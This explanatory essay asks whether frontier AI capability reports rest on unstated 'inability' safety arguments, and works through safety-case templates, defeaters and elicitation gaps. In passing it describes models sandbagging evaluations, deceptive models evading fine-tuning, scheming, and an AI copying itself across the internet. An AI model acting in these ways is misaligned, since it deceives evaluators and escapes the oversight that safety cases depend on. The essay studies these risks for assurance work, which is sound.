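# Do frontier AI capability reports already contain a safety argument? The implicit inability defence and its critics

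## What are capability reports, safety cases and inability arguments?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they publish some of the results. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, the makers of a dangerous system write out an argument that it is safe enough before it goes into service. Engineers call this argument a safety case. People disagree about whether the published test results for AI models already amount to one.

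Suppose a developer tests its new model on forty hacking exercises. The model solves three, and the developer publishes a report that gives this score and concludes that the model is fit for release. That conclusion depends on at least three assumptions. The first is that a model that fails these exercises would also fail at real attacks. The second is that the testers drew out the best the model can do, since more patient criminals may draw out more. The third is that the exercises cover the main ways such a model could do damage. The report addresses none of these assumptions, so a reader could believe every number in it and still think the release was a mistake.

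In an implicit argument, which logicians call an enthymeme, the conclusion and some of the evidence are published but the premises that connect them are not. People often argue this way, and it usually does no harm because everybody accepts the missing premise. The argument in the example is an inability argument, in which the developer holds that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even with no safeguards in place. Its missing premises are much less obvious.

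### Capability reports

A capability report is a published account by a developer or outside evaluator of tests for dangerous capabilities in one model. It is often part of a system card or model card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used the name more narrowly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of its policy for managing catastrophic risk, introduced "Capability Reports" in October 2024. In a Capability Report, staff attested that a model was far enough from certain dangerous levels of ability to stay under its current protections. They had to go beyond test scores and make "an affirmative case" that the dangerous level was sufficiently far away. This meant mapping the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse the model, and producing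 strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. Staff also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, and to forecast informally how far later improvements would raise the scores. The report then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had already reached the dangerous level.

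So the original Capability Report was, at least on paper, an explicit argument. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that safety case methods had inspired its new procedures. But outsiders were not going to read the full argument. Anthropic promised the public "summaries" of the reports, without sensitive details, and describes the 2024 report as "internal" in the version history on its website. A Capability Report in Anthropic's sense was therefore a different document from a published capability report in the ordinary sense, and what is true of one need not be true of the other.

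Anthropic used the term "Capability Report" for sixteen months, until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The term now appears only in the policy's log of past changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has a Risk Report, which covers all of the company's publicly deployed models together and comes out every three to six months. In it, Anthropic commits to going beyond capabilities by explaining how capabilities, possible routes to harm and protective measures fit together, assessing the overall level of risk, and giving its reasons if it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes the Risk Report itself, with redactions.

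Anthropic still publishes system cards alongside its Risk Reports. Under the February 2026 rules, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion, in the system card or elsewhere, of how the new model changes the analysis. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the Risk Reports. Someone who wants both the newest test results and the company's full reasoning about risk now has to read two documents published on different schedules.

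### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Anthropic's policy is an example of a safety framework, which is a developer's own plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. A framework applies to all of a company's most advanced models, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out, whereas a safety case concerns one system. When they wrote, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks before an international summit in 2025, and four had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. These documents began as voluntary undertakings, but they have had some legal influence since. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws for which they have served as a foundation. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research centre from which Buhl and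 colleagues published their paper.)

Most frameworks of this kind are built around capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. Anthropic's 2024 policy set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use these weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra was the first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

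Thresholds let a developer turn test results into a decision. If the results fall well short of the threshold, the developer may release the model with ordinary protections. This assumes that a model below the threshold poses no unacceptable risk, which Buhl and colleagues give as an example of what safety frameworks leave implicit. In their view, a developer who wants to build a safety case on its framework has to justify the framework, including the choice of thresholds, as well as confirm that it followed it. For the developer with the forty hacking exercises, reporting that the model is below the threshold would therefore be of limited help. Readers would learn which rule the developer applied, but they would still have to trust that the rule is a good one and that the exercises can detect when a model has crossed the threshold.

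Anthropic has moved partly towards this view. Its earlier policies attached a list of required protections to each capability level. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" for future capability levels and prefers to state what sort of argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold and which kinds of attacker the argument should address. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

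### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why people should accept a system as safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and backs each step with evidence. The usual definition goes back to British military procurement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the Ministry of Defence's standard 00-56, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that their systems were safe by following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. Usually the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board of directors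 or a regulator.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate these components with an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the illustration, it includes the model's size and training, the kind of access users have, the monitoring of their activity, and an expiry condition. Under that condition, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for a certain amount of further training, and must write a new safety case once the model has used up that allowance.

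The objectives define what "safe enough" means. Buhl and colleagues suppose that the developer considers it unacceptable to have a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% as a possible limit on the probability of catastrophe over a model's whole deployment, which is ten thousand times more permissive if the deployment lasts about a year. Both figures are only illustrations, but they show how much depends on the objectives, which a bare test report can omit altogether.

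The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the developer has met the objectives, with a statement of its confidence in each claim. The illustration uses an inability argument. Its main claim is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried to, and the developer breaks this down into claims that the system lacks particular capabilities it would need. The evidence is everything that supports the claims. In the illustration, it includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, the results of consulting experts on where to set thresholds, the test results with the code that produced them, a report by outside testers who tried to make the model do harm, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. Buhl and colleagues say they do not claim that such a safety case would be sufficient or sound, even for models of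 the near future.

On their account, a safety case must explain why its information gives enough assurance, so it is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information" or a checklist of good practices. The developer also bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Measured against these four components, the report on the forty exercises contains evidence and a conclusion, but it barely defines its scope beyond naming the model. It states no objective, so readers cannot tell what chance of a serious break-in the developer would accept. The argument is also missing, or at least unwritten, which is the safety engineers' main complaint.

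Some safety researchers argue that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review effectively. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

To make the structure visible, authors of safety cases often use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which AISI lists as a standard method together with a similar one, Goal Structuring Notation. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a document, measurement or test result that people can inspect. An argument, in the notation's special sense of the word, is the reason why the evidence supports the claim. For the hacking exercises the three lines might run:

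- Claim: this model cannot carry out a damaging attack on a company's network.
- Argument: a damaging attack takes skills at least as advanced as those that the forty exercises require.
- Evidence: the model solved three of the forty exercises.

The developer in the example published the third line and something like the first. In a real safety case, a claim usually rests on several smaller claims, each with its own argument and evidence. The whole forms a tree, with one claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

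### The four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could give for a system's safety into four families. An inability argument is that AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that they could not cause one given the measures that restrict them. A trustworthiness argument is that systems which could cause a catastrophe will not, because they robustly behave as their developers intend. A deference argument is that AI systems are safe because AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge them to be. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use the four roughly in this order as AI becomes more powerful, relying mainly on inability at first.

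Developers use the term "safeguards" for refusals, filters and monitoring, which do not all belong to the same one of these families. Filters and monitoring restrict a system from outside, so an argument based on them is a control argument. A model's refusal to help with an attack is part of its own behaviour and falls under trustworthiness.

An inability argument has to hold with the safeguards removed, which for Clymer and colleagues includes the case where the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic accordingly told its staff to test versions of a model without the safety training that could hide what the model can do. If the model in the example left thirty-seven exercises unsolved because it refused to attempt them, its developer has learned how the model behaves but very little about its ability. One of the six steps in Clymer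 and colleagues' standard inability argument is that the model still fails after testers have trained it specifically to succeed.

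## What do the defenders of capability reports claim?

The observation that capability reports already rest on an inability argument comes mainly from people who want developers to write safety cases. They made it to show that developers could write them, since developers already collect much of the evidence and reason in roughly the right way. The observation can also be used to defend the reports as they stand. If the reports already contain the argument, even unstated, the safety engineers' complaint that it is missing is much weaker.

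The main statements date from 2024 and come from a small circle of researchers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by a team from GovAI and AISI, sets out an inability argument about hacking that developers could adapt to their own models. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* is a shorter account for a wider public. Two of the GovAI members, Marie Buhl and Jonas Schuett, also worked on the general paper on safety cases by Buhl and colleagues. Tomek Korbak, who had worked on the hacking template, and Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the four families of argument, both worked on *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024). Because of this overlap, agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

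Readers of this literature can easily run together four claims of rising strength:

- Reliance: a developer who infers safety from poor test results is tacitly relying on an inability argument.
- Reconstruction: somebody can write that argument out, including the premises that the report omits.
- Equivalence: the report is therefore already a safety case in substance, and writing out the argument would change only its form.
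- No alternative: inability is the only argument for safety that developers can make at present.

The equivalence claim depends on the reconstruction claim, which depends on the reliance claim. The claim that there is no alternative is somewhat separate, because it is about the state of safety research, not the contents of any report.

### Developers rely on an unstated argument

The AI Security Institute makes the claim most plainly, calling the inability argument "the implicit argument we make whenever we use capability evaluations" to demonstrate safety. The claim covers only evaluations used for that purpose. A developer may also publish scores to compare models or to warn people of a danger, and such a report contains no safety argument. Once a developer concludes that a model has reached a dangerous level, as OpenAI did for Astra's hacking abilities in September 2026, it can no longer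 rely on inability and has to point to its safeguards instead.

Goemans and colleagues make a more factual claim, that developers of current systems "largely rely on implicit or explicit inability arguments". They find implicit safety arguments in several parts of developers' practice, including risk models, which describe who could cause which harm and how, and proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for harmful ones. Buhl and colleagues likewise write of arguments "implicit in existing safety frameworks". If they are right, some of the reasoning lies outside the capability report. The report on the forty hacking exercises would contain the score, and any reason for the choice of threshold would be in the company's framework.

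Buhl and colleagues discuss the reports more directly, writing that "system cards arguably already make inability arguments". They cite one document from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but do not show where the argument appears in either. Balesni and colleagues write that developers are "relying primarily on inability arguments" to suggest that current systems cannot cause catastrophic harm. This is a background remark in a paper on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

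Lawrence Chan works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a news article from around the start of 2025, reports his view that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The journalist then explains the reasoning by asking how an AI that does badly on a biology quiz could help anyone make a bioweapon. The unstated premise is that helping with a bioweapon takes at least the knowledge that the quiz tests.

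An easy test is good support for a premise of this kind as long as the model fails it. Failing an easy quiz is strong evidence that the model lacks a harder ability, but passing it is weak evidence that the model has that ability. The argument therefore stops working when scores rise, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. This was already happening by the time of the article. Models had matched human experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on one part of Lab-Bench, a biology test released that July, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. That part involved correcting faulty laboratory instructions, which is closer to practical work than a quiz.

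All of these statements are the judgements of informed people, and none comes from a systematic survey of published reports. Still, if a developer's only ground for calling a model safe is that it did badly on tests, the developer must be relying on a premise that connects the two, and the obvious candidate is that the model is unable to do harm. This reasoning doesn't show how often developers are in that position, since a report may also cite refusals, filters and monitoring.

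### Somebody can write the argument out

Goemans and colleagues say their template aims to "make explicit the implicit argument for safety" based on tests of models. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until each remaining claim is specific enough for a test result or a document to support it. The template is the best evidence that the implicit argument can be reconstructed. The AI Security Institute adds that people who believe current systems are safe largely because they are too weak to cause harm should be able to put that belief into words. Buhl and colleagues, writing in 2024, agree that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments. They thought it plausible, though not certain, that existing techniques were adequate for the systems of the time.

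Balesni and colleagues identify more exactly which parts go unstated. They describe most tests for dangerous capabilities as a four-step procedure. First, evaluators map the abilities that a harmful act requires and how these depend on one another. Second, they design tasks to measure those abilities. Third, they run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do that task. Fourth, they combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Balesni and colleagues say that in practice evaluators usually do not draw the map or assign explicit probabilities.

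The developer in the running example did only the middle part of this procedure, which was running its forty tasks. To fill in the rest, a reader might suppose that a damaging break-in requires finding a flaw in a company's software, exploiting it, and then moving through the network unnoticed. The reader would then have to decide how the three solved exercises bear on each step. Another reader could break down the attack differently from the same report. One might treat going unnoticed as essential, so that a model without that skill is harmless, while the other might think that a fast and noisy attack does enough damage. Both would have an inability argument, but at most one of the two would be the developer's own.

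Reconstruction can mean either that an argument of the right form exists or that a reader can work out which argument the developer actually relied on. Goemans and colleagues show that such an argument exists. They do not try to show which argument any developer relied on, because their template is meant for developers to fill in and does not interpret any company's report.

Stating a premise is also much easier than supporting it. Clymer and colleagues studied the assumptions behind capability tests partly because proposals for regulating AI were vague about them. One such proposal was a California bill that would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" excluding hazardous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues think developers can build and run the tests without new research, but that characterising the assumptions carefully could take significant research progress. Their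 example is further training, which testers use to draw out hidden abilities. It can fail because the model would succeed by a different method from the one demonstrated, or because the demonstrations are too few or too similar. Balesni and colleagues likewise say that nobody has yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions in their proposed arguments about scheming.

### The report is already a safety case

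Nobody in this literature seems to have claimed outright that a capability report is equivalent to a safety case. Two phrases come closest, but their writers do not develop them. In Transformer, the journalist writes that models' poor results had provided "an implicit safety case" for releasing them. The phrase is the journalist's, not Chan's, and the article does not compare any report with the requirements of a safety case. Balesni and colleagues write that inability arguments have been "core to safety cases so far", which appears to count the justifications that developers had given by 2024 as safety cases. But they also write that making a safety case means specifying unacceptable outcomes and then giving structured arguments that these will not happen, which a list of scores with a conclusion attached does not do.

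The AI Security Institute would like organisations to begin applying templates like its own to real systems, and Buhl and colleagues advise developers to begin producing and sharing safety cases. Their own recommendations would be odd if every system card were already a safety case, so they count against treating the two as equivalent.

Buhl and colleagues also have a more basic reason, which follows from their demand that a developer justify its framework as well as follow it. They expect most of an inability argument to consist of defending the choice of thresholds and the validity of the tests, so a report without that defence leaves out most of the argument. The tests need both internal validity, which means they measure what they are meant to measure, and external validity, which means their results hold outside the test.

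Google DeepMind uses the language of safety cases and also distinguishes evaluation results from the safety case itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out the company's research plans, has a section on the "inability safety case". To gather evidence for such a case, the company's researchers first define a set of tasks they believe correlate closely with the abilities needed for severe harm. A model's failure on these tasks is then evidence within the safety case, but the correlation is a premise that someone has to defend.

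DeepMind has also published a full inability argument about scheming for one of its models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) calls the argument "unusually explicit" about its structure, compared with most public justifications for releasing frontier models. This suggests that developers usually leave the structure unstated, which supports the claim that they rely on an implicit argument, but it doesn't support the view that the stated and unstated versions are interchangeable. The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that even the written-out cases for AI fall short, because they mostly justify a finished system instead of following it from design to retirement.

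A defender of equivalence could answer that the substance of an argument is whether its premises are true, and that experts who read a system card know the premises without being told. For very weak models this is fairly persuasive. Clymer and colleagues remark that GPT-2, an early language model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and few readers would demand a long document to prove it. But they add that better tools and prompting after release could make AI systems dangerous, so they want developers to show a large margin between what a model can do and what would be harmful. An expert can't supply the size of that margin from general knowledge, because it depends on which tests the developer ran and how hard it tried to make the model succeed.

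### There is no other argument

None of these authors claims outright that inability is the only available argument, either. Goemans and colleagues say they chose inability because they regard it as the "simplest and best understood" way to argue that a system will not do a particular thing. They also name two others, control and trustworthiness.

Buhl and colleagues come closest to the stronger claim. They write that control, trustworthiness and deference arguments lack well-established supporting methods and that nobody has stress tested them in the real world. That is a judgement about the quality of the evidence in 2024, and they also say that developers may choose among the different strategies. They expect inability to lose its central place in the long run, because models will eventually cross the thresholds, so they think safety cases will stay useful only if other arguments are developed.

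Others were more optimistic about control. Clymer and colleagues rated control arguments about as practical as inability arguments, and better suited to much more powerful models. Balesni and colleagues made control one of their three core arguments about scheming. They gave arguments that a model has good intentions only a supporting role, because they thought the science was too young.

The worry that Transformer reports is about timing. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on control, predicted that inability arguments would fail "over the next year". Chan said that the field was "not at all" ready for models to gain dangerous abilities soon, and the article describes the tests of countermeasures as rudimentary and unstandardised. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the hacking template at AISI, had written that nobody could yet build full safety cases that would scale to significantly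 more advanced models. None of this implies that inability is the only argument. Other arguments exist in outline, but developers might need them before they are strong enough.

The AI Security Institute makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It expects safety cases for stronger models will usually still contain some claims about inability. For example, a developer who relies on filters to stop criminals from misusing a model must also argue that the model could not do serious harm on its own initiative. It is unclear how long even this more modest claim will hold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case about scheming in which inability is one line of argument, and its writers expect to remove that line from any future version.

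### Limits that the authors admit

Goemans and colleagues and the AI Security Institute both call the template a proof of concept. It covers only hacking, and only the decision to release a model, not the decision to train one. Goemans and colleagues state that it "does not guarantee safety", since some of its claims could turn out to be false and undermine the conclusion. They did not think anyone could yet produce a complete safety case for a frontier model, covering every risk over the system's whole life.

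The institute also points out that a full case would need arguments about the organisation behind the model. It might have to show, for example, that the company has an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. The template omits these arguments, which affect how far anyone can trust the test results. Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure to release a model could tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which it performs badly. If the developer in the example had picked its forty exercises that way, the score of three would be accurate but very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

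The template also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. The AI Security Institute leaves open where the thresholds should lie. Goemans and colleagues assume someone else has already weighed the benefits and decided what risk is acceptable. They write "no unacceptable cyber risk" instead of giving a number because they do not think anyone can reliably evaluate a numerical limit at present.

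They also treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. Doing so could change the conclusion considerably. If an argument needed ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten were true, even though a reader who checked them one by one might not object to any of them.

Goemans and colleagues also say that a lack of reliable data on uplift, the improvement a person gains at a task by using the model, makes an inability safety case less credible. Their template covers whether a model makes an attacker more skilled, and they want further work on whether models also let attackers strike more often or on a larger scale. They say that perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind is uncertainty about whether developers have identified every relevant risk model and how many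 kinds of test are enough.

The AI Security Institute considers the template "a good and indicative argument" for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests reflect real dangerous abilities, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model might be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Suppose the developer in the example had set its threshold at twenty exercises out of forty. A model that solved three and a model that solved eighteen would both be below it, and the report could draw the same conclusion about each. But the testers would have to miss seventeen exercises that the weaker model could solve for that conclusion to fail, compared with only two for the stronger model.

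## What does the inability argument look like when every step is written out?

Two 2024 papers lay out the argument in a form developers could use. Clymer and colleagues list six premises that would fit any kind of catastrophic harm. Goemans and colleagues cover only hacking, working down from the top claim to individual test results. In both versions, the test score is only one of many things that must be right before a reader should conclude that the model is safe.

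### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. On an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, so nobody needs to lock the diamond away or trust the robber's character. To show that an AI system is in the infant's position, a developer has to defend these premises:

1. A red team, which is a group that plays the part of the attackers, has identified strategies that users or the AI system itself could follow to cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the system.
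2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system which fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the team has fine-tuned it, which means trained it further, to succeed at them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them during its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
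6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

Test results directly show only that the system fails the proxy tasks. The other steps are claims about the quality of the tests and the testers, and about the future.

One step in the argument links failing a task to being unable to cause harm. One strategy that Clymer and colleagues consider is an AI system surviving on the internet by earning money and copying itself. Their example of a proxy task is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with nothing but a browser. The test is sensible, but a system that fails it might earn money some other way, so the developer has to explain why failure rules out the strategy.

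The strength of the fine-tuning premise depends on the training method. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, in which the system trains on examples of people doing the task correctly, the current gold standard. If the system still fails after that, they count it as strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the demonstrated method. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for its own successes, is weaker evidence because the system may never find a successful approach that can be rewarded. Training can also go wrong, and a sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist it to hide its abilities.

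Inability can also be temporary. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that cannot help make biological weapons when it is released, but keeps learning from its users and infers the missing steps after hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A developer can keep testing after release, or forecast abilities from the computing power used in training. But finding a problem after release only helps if the developer can still withdraw the system. That is impossible once somebody has stolen or published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

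Red teams will always miss some strategies, and they are unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Clymer and colleagues propose a "margin of safety", which developers can measure by testing the system on easier versions of a dangerous task and on parts of the task. A system that fails even these tests is less likely to become dangerous through an unexpected improvement in scaffolding. They think an inability argument with a large margin could justify a release on its own. But they think developers will eventually be unable to make this argument, because an AI system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

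### From the top claim to a risk model

Goemans and colleagues number the levels of their template. C2.1 is the first claim on level two, E marks evidence, and D marks a defeater, which is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. They move down a level by splitting a claim into parts or by replacing it with a claim about a stand-in. For example, "bad at finding flaws in software" becomes "failed these exercises". Either step can go wrong, so each has a side-claim, marked with an x, that the parts cover the whole claim or that the stand-in is a fair one.

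The top claim is about the safety of the whole system. The claims below it cover separate kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A side-claim, C1.x, adds that the list is complete and that the total risk is acceptable. The template begins below the top claim, at C1.1, the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

At the next level, Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks (C2.1) from novel ones (C2.2). They give no evidence for C2.x, the claim that these two kinds cover every attack, because they regard the two as opposites. But their glossary defines conventional attacks as those using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as those using methods that are currently unknown. A technique that criminals already use but defenders don't yet understand fits neither definition. Defining "novel"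 as everything that is not conventional would close the gap, but the developer would then have more to guard against under C2.2.

Developers can't test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined, so for C2.2 they would instead show that they monitor the model and the wider threat landscape for new kinds of attack, that they have a procedure for revising the safety case, and that they can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it.

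The missing step matters here, even if leaving it out was a drafting slip. Monitoring can show that a new kind of attack is under way, but the claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one. To connect the two, the developer has to assume that the damage would build up slowly enough for someone to notice and react. Goemans and colleagues themselves include among their defeaters the possibility that harm could come faster than monitoring can catch it. This branch also isn't really an inability argument, because it depends on the developer being able to switch the model off.

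Conventional attacks are easier to deal with, because a developer can list the main risk models and test for them. Each risk model in the template combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues define seven tiers of actor, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. Their main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure like a water or energy supply. The next tier up is a "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience. The model "uplifts" the data analyst if it makes the analyst as effective as somebody on a higher tier. The developer has to defend claim C3.1, which is that the model can't do this.

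The developer must cover at least the "easiest" risk models, which involve the least sophisticated abilities that could still cause harm, but it does not have to test every combination of actor, method and target. If the model can't enable even the easiest risk models, Goemans and colleagues think another area of high concern is unlikely.

Inferring that an AI system can't carry out any of the risk models because it fails at the easiest ones saves a great deal of testing. But this assumes that attacks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty and that systems learn to carry out the easier ones first. AI systems may not develop so evenly. A system could be bad at guiding a data analyst through an attack and still save an expert weeks of work by searching a large body of code for flaws. The developer has to justify its choice of risk models in any case (C3.x), either by citing risk analyses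 from recognised outside bodies or by having its own analysis checked.

### From a risk model to a test result

Testers can't let a model attack a real water company, so at this step the template uses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. They propose one set for discovering flaws and another for exploiting them. A computer can grade the exercises by checking whether the solver found the string.

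The developer then needs to know what score would be worrying. Ideally, it would give the same exercises to people from the different tiers, with only an internet search to help them, and use the apprentices' score as the threshold that the model must not exceed. Volunteers may lack the motives and constraints of real criminals, so their scores are an imperfect guide. Developers can also ask experts to estimate how each tier would do.

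Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that only the choice of tasks and the choice of threshold determine whether proxy tasks are adequate (claim C5.x). This is a more substantial assumption than the one about conventional and novel attacks. One of their own defeaters is that adding up scores may miss abilities that come from combining skills, so the method of adding up scores is arguably a third factor.

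The next step is to choose the test set-up. In a human uplift experiment, people try the tasks with the model's help. This shows most directly whether the model makes novices more effective, but it is expensive and hard to design well. In an automated test, the model works as an agent, alone or with some hints from a tester. Automated tests matter because a technically skilled attacker could build such an agent, which might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. The developer needs to defend its choice of set-ups (C6.x), usually with experts' help.

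The score appears only at this point, as C7.1. It comes with a side-claim, C7.x, that testers drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. Goemans and colleagues say this could be false because the testers may have made too little effort (C8.1, "prosaic underelicitation") or the model may be sandbagging (C8.2). Their most demanding standard of effort requires testers to refine prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding and fine-tuning on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for accidental reasons and further work brings little improvement.

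The last bare assumption in the template, C8.x, is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of a misleadingly low score. Goemans and colleagues define too little effort as falling short of what the attacker could foreseeably do. A technique that nobody could foresee at the time of the test, but that makes the model much more capable a year later, therefore falls under neither cause. Clymer and colleagues have a separate premise about the model's continuing inability. The template has no such claim and relies instead on monitoring, revising the safety case and cautious thresholds.

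Goemans and colleagues name eight defeaters and suggest a reply to most of them, but they say a full safety case would have to deal with them more thoroughly.

| Defeater | How the argument could fail | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | A novel attack does its damage before monitoring catches it, or monitoring misses the misuse of a downloadable model | None worked out |
| D2.2 | Strong incentives discourage the developer from withdrawing the model | None worked out |
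| D3.1 | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models omit them | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| D5.1 | Evaluators choose tasks on which the model does badly | Have outsiders check the tasks, or follow a shared standard |
| D5.2 | Combined scores don't reflect the full range of real ability | The same |
| D8.1 | Other people find better ways to use the model and keep them secret | Set cautious thresholds |
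| D8.2 | Attackers have better training examples than the evaluators | Set cautious thresholds |
| D8.3 | A sudden jump in ability lets a deceptive model evade fine-tuning | Track how ability grows across a family of models |

### A worked example

Suppose the developer with the forty hacking exercises trains a stronger model, which solves eight of them. The developer, the exercises and all the hacking scores here are invented. The risk model is a data analyst who attacks a water company. A group of apprentices solved eighteen of the exercises (45%) without help from AI.

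The model scores 20%. With only forty exercises, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10% to 35%, but even the top of it is well below 45%. The developer concludes that the model can't raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice, and from there works back up the tree to the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The interval accounts for luck in which forty exercises the developer happened to use from a larger pool of similar ones, but not for the possibility that the developer used the model badly. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a case that shows how much difference this can make. Anthropic tested a model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR, and got a score of 0.21. METR had already tested the same model on the same tasks and got 0.51,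 about 2.4 times as much.

If the invented model's true score were higher by the same ratio, it would be about 49%, above the apprentices' 45%. The conclusion would reverse even though the model had not changed.

The ratio is only an illustration, because it comes from a different kind of test. RE-Bench measures research engineering on a scale where 0 is the quality of the starting solution given to the model and 1 is that of an expert's solution, so 0.21 does not mean that the model solved 21% of the tasks. Anthropic wrote in its system card for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic got lower performance from the model than METR did, but allows that there may be a good reason for it. Still, the developer in the example is safe only if its model's true score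 is less than 2.25 times the measured one, and the test result does not show that it is.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind recalculated its score on an AI research test to allow several attempts, which raised it from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Such a model has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Suppose the invented model would succeed one time in ten on sixteen of the thirty-two exercises it failed. Ten tries at each would add about ten successes to its score and bring it level with the apprentices. Allowing repeated attempts is realistic because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

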